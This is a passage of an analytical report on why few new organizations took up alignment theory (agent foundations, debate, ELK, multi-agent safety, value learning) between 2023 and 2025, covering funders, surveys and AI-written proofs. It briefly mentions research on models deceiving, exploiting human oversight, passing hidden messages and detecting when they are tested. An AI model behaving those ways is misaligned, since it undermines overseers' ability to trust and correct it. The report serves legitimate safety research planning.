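Some critics think an AI that inferred everyone's preferences perfectly would still be aiming at the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge the assumption that a single score can represent what people value. Suppose a student can't decide between nursing and music. If she valued them equally, an extra £100 a year for nurses would make her choose nursing, but she would probably still be undecided. Her preferences are incomplete, and a reward function can't represent that.

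They also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences change with the situation. They propose that an AI should instead follow norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. An AI accountant, for instance, would refuse to falsify a tax return even if its client preferred that. The proposal handles such cases well, but the AI still has to learn the norms. If it learns them from behaviour, it again has to separate what people think is right from what they do out of habit or weakness.

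*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can satisfy preferences by changing them. A film service could get a customer to crave late films and then supply them. The service would seem to be doing well if it were judged only by whether she gets what she wants.

Economists have long tried to correct their estimates of people's preferences by ignoring choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that deciding what counts as addiction or good information already requires a view about what is good for people. Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion from their theorem. Edelman and colleagues call for "thick" models of value, which would record why someone cares about something and how it fits with their other values. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

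*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that does not infer the programmer's goals. It writes only the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important decisions to the programmer. This is safer than acting on a wrong guess about her goals, but an assistant that never learns what she wants can't warn her that she is about to build the wrong thing.

### Who housed the work

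The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley, has been the main home of research on assistance games since 2016. *AssistanceZero* had eight authors, all at Berkeley, and a grant to CHAI from Open Philanthropy supported the work. CHAI was still publishing on assistance games in 2025, but several of its researchers had moved to more practical work elsewhere. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced assistance games as a student, has a group at MIT with about ten full-time equivalents, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists under language-model safety. Arb Research names Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah among Google DeepMind's safety staff.

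Armstrong and Mindermann did their work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with support from the Leverhulme Trust and MIRI, among others. The institute closed in 2024. By then Armstrong had co-founded Aligned AI, a company that opened in 2022 and had the equivalent of about two full-time staff in 2025. His recent publications include a defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Skalse and Abate worked in Oxford's computer science department.

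The direction's only new organization is the three-person Meaning Alignment Institute. OpenAI funded an early project there that used a chatbot to ask people about their values. The institute is also part of Full Stack Alignment, a collaboration that includes many academics. The collaboration's main paper has 32 authors, but only three list the institute as their affiliation, and most of the others are at universities. The collaboration has brought many more people to work on the institute's ideas without making the institute much bigger.

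### Did AI companies take over the question?

One explanation for the lack of new organizations is that AI companies found a practical answer, which left the theory without a sponsor. Companies now employ far more people to shape models' behaviour than ever worked on the theory. Besides training models on ratings, they write documents describing how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic uses in training. Amanda Askell leads a team at Anthropic that works on Claude's character.

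These documents make much of the inference unnecessary because developers write down the normative assumptions, and the model interprets them using what it has learned from human writing. A developer can also read and correct a document much more easily than a reward function inferred from a million clicks. Edelman and colleagues object that vague principles need constant patching. For example, a rule against slurs can lead an AI moderator to ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

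Open Philanthropy was still funding work on assistance games in 2025, and universities still employed theorists, so the claim that the theory lost its sponsors is too strong. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a different explanation for the neglect of assistance games. They say the computing problems seemed insurmountable, which would have put researchers off whatever the companies did. The companies probably attracted some people who might otherwise have stayed with the theory, as the moves from CHAI suggest, but a few careers are too little evidence to tell how large the effect was.

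The companies have also left some practical questions unanswered. A constitution can instruct a model to ask when it is unsure, but the model still has to judge how unsure it is and whether a question is worth the interruption. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) attributes many failures of AI agents to not tracking this uncertainty. It proposes a version of the assistance game in which the agent assigns probabilities to possible goals written in plain language, so people can read them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses another version to decide when a chatbot should ask. To make its tests more realistic, it gives the chatbot a model of the user that differs from the simulated user the chatbot has to help.

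## Was the work too hard to make progress on?

Difficulty is the most natural explanation for the lack of new organizations, and some researchers who worked on these directions have offered it. But "intractable" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

### Four meanings of "intractable"

A research problem may have no solution, but the existing impossibility proofs are too narrow to show this for value learning or scalable oversight. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values. Li and colleagues proved that no debate protocol can efficiently find the flaw in a fragile argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. Both proofs rest on assumptions that researchers can drop, for example by telling the AI something about how people make mistakes.

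Progress may be possible but slower than the development of AI. MIRI closed its agent foundations team for this reason. Testing the claim would require comparing the pace of past results with a forecast of when people will need them, so a funder who expects slower AI development can reject it without disagreeing about the research.

Some directions may need an idea that only a few people are equipped to have, in which case doubling the number of ordinary researchers would change little. The best evidence comes from problems that did attract new people. None of the 197 proposals in ARC's contest solved ELK, but newcomers to the theory of debate soon repaired a faulty theorem and helped design a better protocol.

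Finally, progress may be real but hard to show to outsiders, so that specialists would agree a result mattered but a technically trained funder could not tell. Agent foundations is the most vulnerable to this. A mathematician can check a theorem about natural latents in an afternoon, but whether it brings anyone closer to a safe AI is a matter of judgement. A funder in this position could pay for better advice rather than abandon the direction.

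### The argument from difficulty

For difficulty to explain the gap, three things have to be true:

1. Researchers in the five directions made less progress per person than researchers elsewhere in AI safety.
2. Potential founders and funders believed this.
3. They stayed away because they believed it.

Progress per person is hard to measure, because there is no common unit for comparing a theorem about self-modifying agents with a test that catches a model lying, and because few people have worked on the theorems. Suppose each researcher in a promising field has a 2% chance of a breakthrough each year. Five researchers would have a 74% chance of making no breakthrough in three years. In an unpromising field, where each researcher's yearly chance is 0.2%, they would have a 97% chance of making none. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after three years without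 a breakthrough, raise the probability that the field is unpromising from 50% to only 57%.

With 100 researchers, the same lack of results would raise the probability above 99%. Arb Research's estimates for agent foundations range from 6 to 33 full-time equivalents, and 33 people would raise it to about 86%. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows that a few years of disappointing work by a handful of people is weak evidence about a research direction.

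### How researchers rated the directions

Surveys are a partial substitute for measuring progress. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take a survey, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Many of those invited had written important papers in the areas covered. Respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, concerned progress from an extra $10 million over two years.

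| Area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Operationalizing values in language models | 4.25 | 3.50 | 4 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 4–5 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 7–8 |
| ELK | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
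| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (interpretability) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |

A score of 3 is neutral, and respondents' average answer on whether $10 million would advance embedded agency was close to that. They were slightly more hopeful about ELK and debate. Multi-agent safety did well in its practical parts but less well in mechanism design, the study of rules that give self-interested agents good incentives.

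Small differences in this table mean little. Ratings of feature and circuit analysis varied so much that its tractability score has a standard error of about 0.6, nearly twice the gap between its score and debate's. All the scores may also be too high. Respondents rated subjects they knew, and 52 of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales. A researcher who had given up on embedded agency years earlier would have been less likely to rate it.

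AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes an earlier survey, from 2024, of about 125 alignment researchers recruited through posts on two online forums. The researchers rated directions on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by methods for correcting existing models, plans to have AI solve alignment, and theory. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had been involved in alignment for less than two years, so the ranking partly reflects the views of newcomers.

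About 18% of the sample, or some 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization. Respondents were good at predicting how the field as a whole would rate each direction, so anyone thinking of founding a theory group in 2024 could have guessed that colleagues would be unenthusiastic. But respondents also generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed and that it left plausible approaches unexplored. AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches itself, warned against concluding that theorists should stop.

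These ratings are decent evidence that researchers thought theory unpromising, but weaker evidence of how much progress was possible. The surveys came too late to guide anyone who founded an organization in 2023, though opinions may have been similar then. Both also predate AI systems that produce large numbers of research-level proofs, and researchers might rate theory differently now that these systems exist.

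### Reasons people gave

A founder could believe that a direction was hard and still avoid it for another reason, such as pay. Founders' own accounts would help settle this, but most of the reasons on record, such as MIRI's and ARC's, come from people who were already doing the research. Laidlaw and colleagues explain why assistance games were neglected, but they are interpreting other people's motives.

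It would be more useful to hear from people who considered founding a group in one of these directions and then chose something else. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd's explanation of what discourages founders is about status, pay and cautious grantmakers. He mentions a shortage of good ideas only as an objection, which he rejects. His list of agendas that could absorb more people includes scalable oversight, cooperative AI and the safety of AIXI-like agents, which fall under three of the five directions. Kidd has an interest in the field's growth, so his optimism is not strong evidence that the work was tractable, but it does show that at least one person who trains and advises future founders did not think these directions were hopeless.

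### Wentworth's argument

A field can also move away from hard problems without anyone deciding it should. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see those results, while nobody can easily measure whether his work will help humanity survive.

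This kind of selection can work quickly, even if nobody compares the importance of the problems. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between an easy problem and a hard one, and every six months funders renew only those with results to show. If 80% of the people on the easy problem have results each time, and 20% of those on the hard one do, then after a year 32 people remain on the easy problem and 2 on the hard one.

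Wentworth adds that people often avoid the hard part before they have tried it. Another newcomer, Carol, wonders how to check an AI whose sensors might be lying, can't think of a way to begin, and turns to something easier within seconds. She then justifies the switch, for instance by reasoning that progress on an easier version must be worth something. Wentworth also thinks company leaders favour theories of safety that let them keep racing.

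He does not think the hard problems are hopeless. In his experience, people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist often see ways to start on them, and he blames recruitment through university clubs for bringing in too few such people. He thinks more of them would help, and he wants them to work somewhat apart from the existing field.

One reviewer, returning to the essay later, argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritization by tractability, because sending ten researchers to fail at a hard problem is a waste if they could solve an easier one that matters. The reviewer also thought Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of participants in the MATS training programme, only about a fifth of whom were undergraduates in recent rounds. Another reviewer found the essay's accounts of selection and flinching insightful,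 but thought people could do excellent work by following their curiosity without attacking the central problem directly.

Critics have also pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most theorists must be wrong about at least some of them. Someone who spends ten years on the wrong hard problem may achieve less than someone who works on easier ones. Work that looks superficial can also turn out to matter. Many linguists and computer scientists once dismissed neural networks as imitating the surface of language, but larger versions of the same networks later did things those skeptics had thought impossible.

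These replies do little to weaken Wentworth's account of selection, because they dispute whether the drift was bad, not whether it happened. Kidd gave some evidence that it did in the discussion under his essay, where he said that MATS had moved from theoretical towards empirical mentors and agendas. He welcomed the change, while one commenter complained that MATS now favoured "useless but easy problems". But another commenter thought the programme was responding to highly paid jobs in machine learning, which would cause the same drift even if theory were easy.

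Wentworth's example fits only some of the five directions. Alice's departure could plausibly describe what happened with ELK, where a newcomer can spend months learning why proposals fail. Wentworth uses debate as his example of easy work, yet no new organization took up its theory. Bob could produce tangible results by running debates between models, but proving that honesty wins debates is much harder and involves dealing with the problem of obfuscated arguments. Selection would favour the experiments over the theory, though both are called debate.

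### Comparison with interpretability and security

Interpretability was also speculative in 2023, and nobody knew whether understanding parts of a network would lead to understanding the whole. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, two areas of interpretability research, its foundations and the analysis of features and circuits, scored about the same as ELK and debate for tractability and lower for importance. Still, McAleese counts seven new interpretability organizations.

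AI security is similar. Access control for AI systems scored 2.75 for tractability, lower than anything in the table above, and supply-chain security scored 3.00. McAleese still counts four new AI security organizations, though they may have worked on other parts of the field. If low expected progress were enough to deter founders, these two fields should also have attracted few new organizations.

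Interpretability offers visible results. Within months, a small group may find part of a network that responds to mentions of a particular city, and it can show this to a funder who knows little mathematics. The finding may do nothing for safety, but the group can cite it in its next funding application. Wentworth was less critical of interpretability than of most alignment work. In discussion of his essay, he said interpretability might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

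The difficulty of showing progress therefore explains the contrast between interpretability and agent foundations better than the difficulty of making progress does. But it explains little about multi-agent safety, because experiments with groups of agents also produce visible results within months, and experts rated the practical parts of the subject as highly as applied interpretability.

### AI systems that write proofs

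On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, produced largely by a model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If theoretical work can take this little computing power, a direction that was too slow for human researchers might become practical.

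The manuscripts need checking first. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error in one, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results come with a computer-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that he also said people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

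A computer check does not remove every doubt about a written proof. OpenAI had earlier published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, but the computer had not checked the proof that readers would find in the paper.

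Alignment theory could benefit from such checks. For example, an attempt to write the original proof for prover-estimator debate in Lean would have failed at the faulty step. Lean helps much less when a theorem is true but its definitions are wrong for the purpose. It will accept a valid proof that a self-modifying agent is "safe" even if the theorem defines "safe" differently from what people need.

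If AFFINE is right that AI will help mostly with well-posed mathematics, the theory of debate should gain the most, since several of its questions are stated precisely in terms of computational complexity. OpenAI claims major results in computational complexity, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof when OpenAI released it. ELK and agent foundations would gain less because they have fewer questions precise enough for an AI to try to prove.

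Reading the proofs could also become the most time-consuming part of the work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If a specialist needs a week to check each manuscript, checking 722 manuscripts would occupy about 15 specialists for a year. Agent foundations may not have that many full-time researchers.

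There is little evidence from alignment theory itself. Demski's remark that a recent version of Claude lets him keep making progress is one researcher's impression, and it doesn't show whether he is proving results faster or asking better questions. Mint and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) list fields that the release covers, from number theory to statistical physics, but neither mentions alignment. The release shows that AI can greatly reduce the effort needed to attempt some mathematical problems, but gives little indication of how many problems in alignment theory are of that kind.

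Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't necessarily resolve MIRI's objection. If the same models speed up AI research as much as they speed up theory, theorists will finish sooner but also have less time.

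## Were funders missing?

Between 2023 and 2025, most of the money for independent alignment research came from philanthropic funders. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its funding comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures.

### Who paid for alignment research

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates how much the main donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The table shows some of these estimates, in millions of dollars.

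| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

These are rough estimates from public information. They include policy work as well as research, and they count some money twice because funders sometimes give through each other. Even so, Coefficient Giving clearly supplied more than two thirds of the money in 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.

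Such concentration makes a founder's prospects depend on very few people. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. With five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts rises to 83%. Additional funders help less if they copy each other, and in 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought that many smaller institutions took their cues from Open Philanthropy.

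In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of the field's philanthropy, and said other donors could correct its blind spots. It also admitted being slow to act on its view that technical safety work was becoming more valuable. Many of its main grantees wanted to get less than half their money from any one source, so a dollar from another donor could let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. A theory group with no other donor could not benefit from this.

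Until November 2022 there was a second very large donor. The FTX Future Fund opened that February with a goal of giving away at least $100 million in its first year, and its staff resigned when the exchange collapsed. ARC decided to return $1.25 million it had received from FTX's foundation. Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant of the same size to ARC that November, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. The grant made up for the returned money, but ARC was already an established organization with a well-known leader.

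Others found funding scarce. A commenter on Hobbhahn's 2023 essay said that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, could hire only one engineer in the coming months for lack of funds, and that fewer than half of the latest participants in the MATS training programme had received money for independent research. The commenter later added that the value of such groups was too uncertain for this to prove a funding shortage. The Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place for a newcomer to apply, but its manager expected it to favour independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations, even if its income doubled. The fund's grants run from $5,000 to $200,000, and the largest would pay for about one researcher for a year.

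### What a funding shortage would have to explain

The argument that money was the obstacle has three premises:

1. Credible teams in the five directions wanted to start organizations.
2. Funders turned them down or gave them too little.
3. With more money, these teams would have become lasting organizations.

A general funding shortage would have hurt interpretability too, yet seven new interpretability organizations opened in the same three years. Either funders were less willing to pay for theory, or interpretability groups could get money that theorists could not.

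The total amount of money can't have been the obstacle. New organizations in the five directions had about 15 full-time equivalent staff in 2025. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $3 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed that year. A tenfold expansion would have cost $30 million, or about 18% of Coefficient Giving's smaller 2024 total. It could have afforded that, though it would have been a big commitment to unproven research.

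### What Open Philanthropy wanted to fund

In 2023, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy replied to Hobbhahn's essay, saying that the funder intended to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to back some new organizations. The officer added that readers who tried to start one would not necessarily find it easy to raise money from it, and was also very unsure how to seed research organizations.

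Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of agent foundations research at MIRI despite having doubts about it. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 while stating strong reservations about the institute's research, which Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. In 2020 it recommended a further $7.7 million over two years. MIRI still had ample reserves when it closed the agent foundations team, so Open Philanthropy's doubts did not force the closure.

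In February 2025 Open Philanthropy published a request for technical safety proposals, offering about $40 million over five months. The request listed 21 research areas, most of them experimental. Grants could range from credits for using AI models to seed money for a new organization.

| Direction | Nearest areas in the 2025 request |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | None by name; possibly "conceptual clarity" about AI risk or "new moonshots" |
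| Theory of scalable oversight | Experiments on how models exploit weaknesses in human oversight |
| ELK | Monitoring a model's internal activity; estimating rare misbehaviour from its internals |
| Multi-agent safety | Hidden messages between models |
| Value learning | None by name |

Of the five directions, ELK fit Open Philanthropy's request best, since its scope included both ARC's current research and probes for deception. The request also included the theory of why training favours some solutions over others, an area that suits groups such as Timaeus better than any of the five directions does. A specialist in debate protocols or assistance games could have applied under a general heading, but would have had little reason to think Open Philanthropy wanted such work.

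This is the best evidence that funders favoured other subjects, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to. The researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed at about the same time were lukewarm about embedded agency too. If a funder declines to pay for agent foundations because it thinks progress is unlikely, a disappointed applicant will blame the funder, who will blame the difficulty of the problem. Readers can separate the two explanations only if someone shows that the funder misjudged the problem.

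Multi-agent safety had specialist funders, although it hardly featured in the request. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced a $10 million call in 2026, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, lists cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of its three priorities within AI safety. Researchers still founded very few organizations in this direction, despite its good scores.

### Teams that asked, and the people who read the applications

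Some credible teams did seek funding. A member of Cadenza Labs, the lie-detection group, commented on Hobbhahn's essay that the group was looking for money to continue its research. Cadenza survived but stayed small. The former MIRI researchers also applied, both individually and through the AFFINE network. They received enough to keep working but little for building an institution.

Funders disagree about how common such teams were. thezvi (2025), a blogger who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes in the guide *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that worthy applicants were hard to find in 2021, plentiful in 2024, and more numerous in 2025 than the fund could support. The guide has a section for groups working on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. By contrast, Coefficient Giving reports in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that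 funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see.

Both accounts could be accurate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates the applications it receives, and thezvi says that many of the 2025 applicants were outgrowing what the fund could give. Coefficient Giving starts from a list of gaps, including policy work in neglected countries, better security software, and organizations to audit AI companies. The item closest to any of the five directions is a project on better specifications for how models should behave, which is practical work related to value learning. Coefficient Giving's complaint that nobody applies is therefore weak evidence about theorists, who may not have known it was interested in their applications.

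Coefficient Giving also lacked people to read proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, says that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have handled usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them.

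Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled because he could immediately name five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Temporary evaluators at the fund also gave away millions after a month or two of work. He argued that if this was easy, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it was hard, the fund should stop. The author replied that good organizations may have unmet needs because they want other donors, because their extra spending would be worthwhile but not as good as the alternatives, or because they are waiting in the queue. The author added that seeking out founders takes far more time than answering applications.

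A shortage of grantmakers probably hurts small theory groups more than most. According to the recruitment post, a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year, or more than $20,000 an hour over 1,500 working hours. If a group requests $300,000 for an unfamiliar mathematical agenda that takes 40 hours to assess, the grantmaker would be moving $7,500 an hour, and might sensibly renew a large grant to a familiar group instead. This could happen even if nobody disliked theory. The theory group would wait or never apply, so a search for rejected proposals would not find it.

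Few founders publish their rejections. One who did had tried to build a system to automate safety research, which is outside the five directions. The start-up raised $125,000 from an investor in 2025 and later sent Coefficient Giving a $1 million budget. Coefficient Giving turned the start-up down in April 2026, citing too little research experience. The founder thought small grants could do more harm than good because they kept people trying without enough money to succeed. The founder also said the non-profit side of the field effectively had one big funder to convince.

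That founder had reason to be bitter, though funders can fairly ask about research experience. Still, the complaint about small grants also applies to the five directions. A group that receives six months of salary for two people has to start writing its next application almost immediately. The evidence that theory groups received small grants is stronger than the evidence that funders refused strong proposals for larger ones.

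### Public money for theory

Government programmes are a useful test because one of them explicitly invited theoretical work. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners included Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, and several companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI wanted outside researchers to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

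Two of the five directions had clear places in the programme:

- *Computational Complexity Theory* invited work on formal guarantees and impossibility results for scalable oversight.
- *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* covered tests of oversight methods, including debate.
- *Economic Theory and Game Theory* sought rules and incentives that would lead self-interested AI agents to good outcomes.

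Learning theory also had its own page, which focused mainly on how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations. Proposals on other questions were welcome if they were relevant to stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions or to building systems that would not attempt them.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60, about one in 13. This shows that many researchers would work on alignment if someone paid them to. Some of the rejected applicants probably had good ideas, and 41 teams submitted full applications but received no funding. But most of the applicants already have jobs at institutions, and a researcher who wants money for a project may not want to run an organization.

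AISI highlighted three awards to show the programme's range. LawZero is building Scientist AI, which has one part that proposes explanations and another that checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to questions about AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

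Recipients announced other grants themselves. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced two years of funding for five researchers in Tübingen who will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported awards for projects by two of its fellows. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), the two fellows were among four Canadian researchers who will receive up to $165,000 a year.

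Of these six awards, one went to a new organization, LawZero, and five to people at universities or existing institutes. Six out of 60 is a small sample, and it may over-represent universities, which have press officers to publicise their awards when a two-person non-profit does not. Still, the split fits the programme's payment terms. Start-ups, non-profits and independent teams could apply, but UK AISI's *How to apply* says that the institute pays monthly in arrears. A new group with a one-year, £600,000 project would have to find £50,000 for its first month before receiving anything. A university can cover that from its general budget, but a founder who has just left a job probably can't.

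Grant size also mattered. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. At £150,000 a year per researcher, the average grant would pay one person for three years, or three people for one year. That is enough for a good research project, but it would be a precarious way to start an institute.

The Alignment Project is therefore decent evidence that money alone draws researchers to theory without producing many organizations. It is weaker evidence about 2023 and 2024, because it came after them. AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but now says on the project's page that a similar programme is unlikely that year, though it expects to run other academic grants. A founder who hoped to use a first grant to win a second from the same source would have been disappointed.

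ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is more than twice as large, but it funds work on guaranteed-safe AI, so mathematicians could get money from it only for theorems on that subject. It may have drawn some people away from agent foundations or debate, and they would have been easier to recruit to those subjects if similar sums had been available.

Programmes with industry money funded theory less often. The AI Safety Fund, which Frontier Model Forum companies support, gave 11 recipients more than $5 million in total, mostly for evaluations, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists only one project on multi-agent oversight. The recipient was the Institute for Decentralized AI, which is part of another institute.

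### What venture capital would pay for

Interpretability and security firms could also raise money from investors. Goodfire, which sells tools for looking inside models, raised $50 million in April 2025 from a group that included Anthropic. Irregular, which tests how well models can hack and defend computer systems, raised $80 million that September. Both sums were much larger than anything a theory group had received by then.

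An investor needs a share in something that could become very valuable. If one pays £1 million for a tenth of a company and hopes to get back ten times as much, the company must become worth £100 million, even if the investor's share never shrinks. A security firm might reach that value by charging every large AI developer to test its models. A group that proves a theorem about debate would normally publish it, and every developer could then use it for free. The theorem might be worth far more to the world than the security product, but the group could collect almost none of that value. Keeping the theorem secret would not help much, since other researchers need to check the proof.

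Mathematical research can attract investors when customers want the result. Theorem began as a research non-profit with a grant from Open Philanthropy and is now a start-up backed by the early-stage investor Y Combinator. It develops ways to prove that AI-written code does what it should. Banks and software companies already pay a great deal to find errors in code.

The same pressure can change a company after it opens. The founder whose $1 million budget Coefficient Giving declined had joined an accelerator, a training programme for start-ups. There, the founder found that most of the safety companies investors would fund sold security software that sits between a model and its users. Founders in the programme had to give up much of their original safety plan or go back to grants. The Alignment Project offered its recipients access to private investors, but only for "commercial alignment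 solutions".

Venture capital therefore explains part of the difference between theory and interpretability, but not all of it, because some of the new interpretability groups were non-profits that competed for the same grants as everyone else. It also doesn't explain why multi-agent safety attracted few new organizations, since a product is easy to imagine there. Companies that let AI agents trade with each other will want to know who an agent belongs to and whether it does what it agreed to do.

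### A large grant in 2026

The clearest test of the third premise came in 2026, after the period this report covers, when Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's organization. The grant was Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety and more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution says the grant was confirmed just six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

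Funding did lead to a new organization in this case. By August, Resolution had secured offices and was approaching 30 staff, according to *Open Thread 445*. Some of them already worked in the field, since Resolution had merged with Timaeus. If all eight of Timaeus's staff joined, they would make up more than a quarter of the total. Still, 30 people is twice as many as all the new organizations in the five directions employed in 2025, although not everyone at Resolution works on those directions.

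Similar funding in 2023 might not have had the same effect. Irving was working elsewhere and was not seeking funding. Resolution's plan also depends on AI systems that can help with theoretical research, which were much weaker then. Orthogonal stayed tiny despite its grants. It received far less than Resolution, but enough to pay more than one person if the founder had wanted to hire and had found suitable people.

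Coefficient Giving's reasons for moving faster suggest that it had changed too. It now expects very powerful AI sooner and wants new organizations to be ready if much more philanthropic money arrives. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved an initial $10 million for an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields Medal winner who is setting it up. A mathematician interested in agent foundations could not have counted on that kind of response three years earlier.

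Further funding may depend on the AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next wave of funding to two stock-market listings. Resolution also expects money from Anthropic's listing and from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. If so, a fall in the companies' share prices could leave many safety groups short of money at once, much as FTX's collapse did.

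Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and said it hoped to hear from people working at the leading AI companies.

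## Were founders missing?

More money produces new organizations in a research direction only if someone can lead them. A leader, or a pair of leaders, must be able to originate a research agenda and to recruit, manage and pay a team to pursue it. Either ability could have been scarce between 2023 and 2025.

### Thinkers and managers

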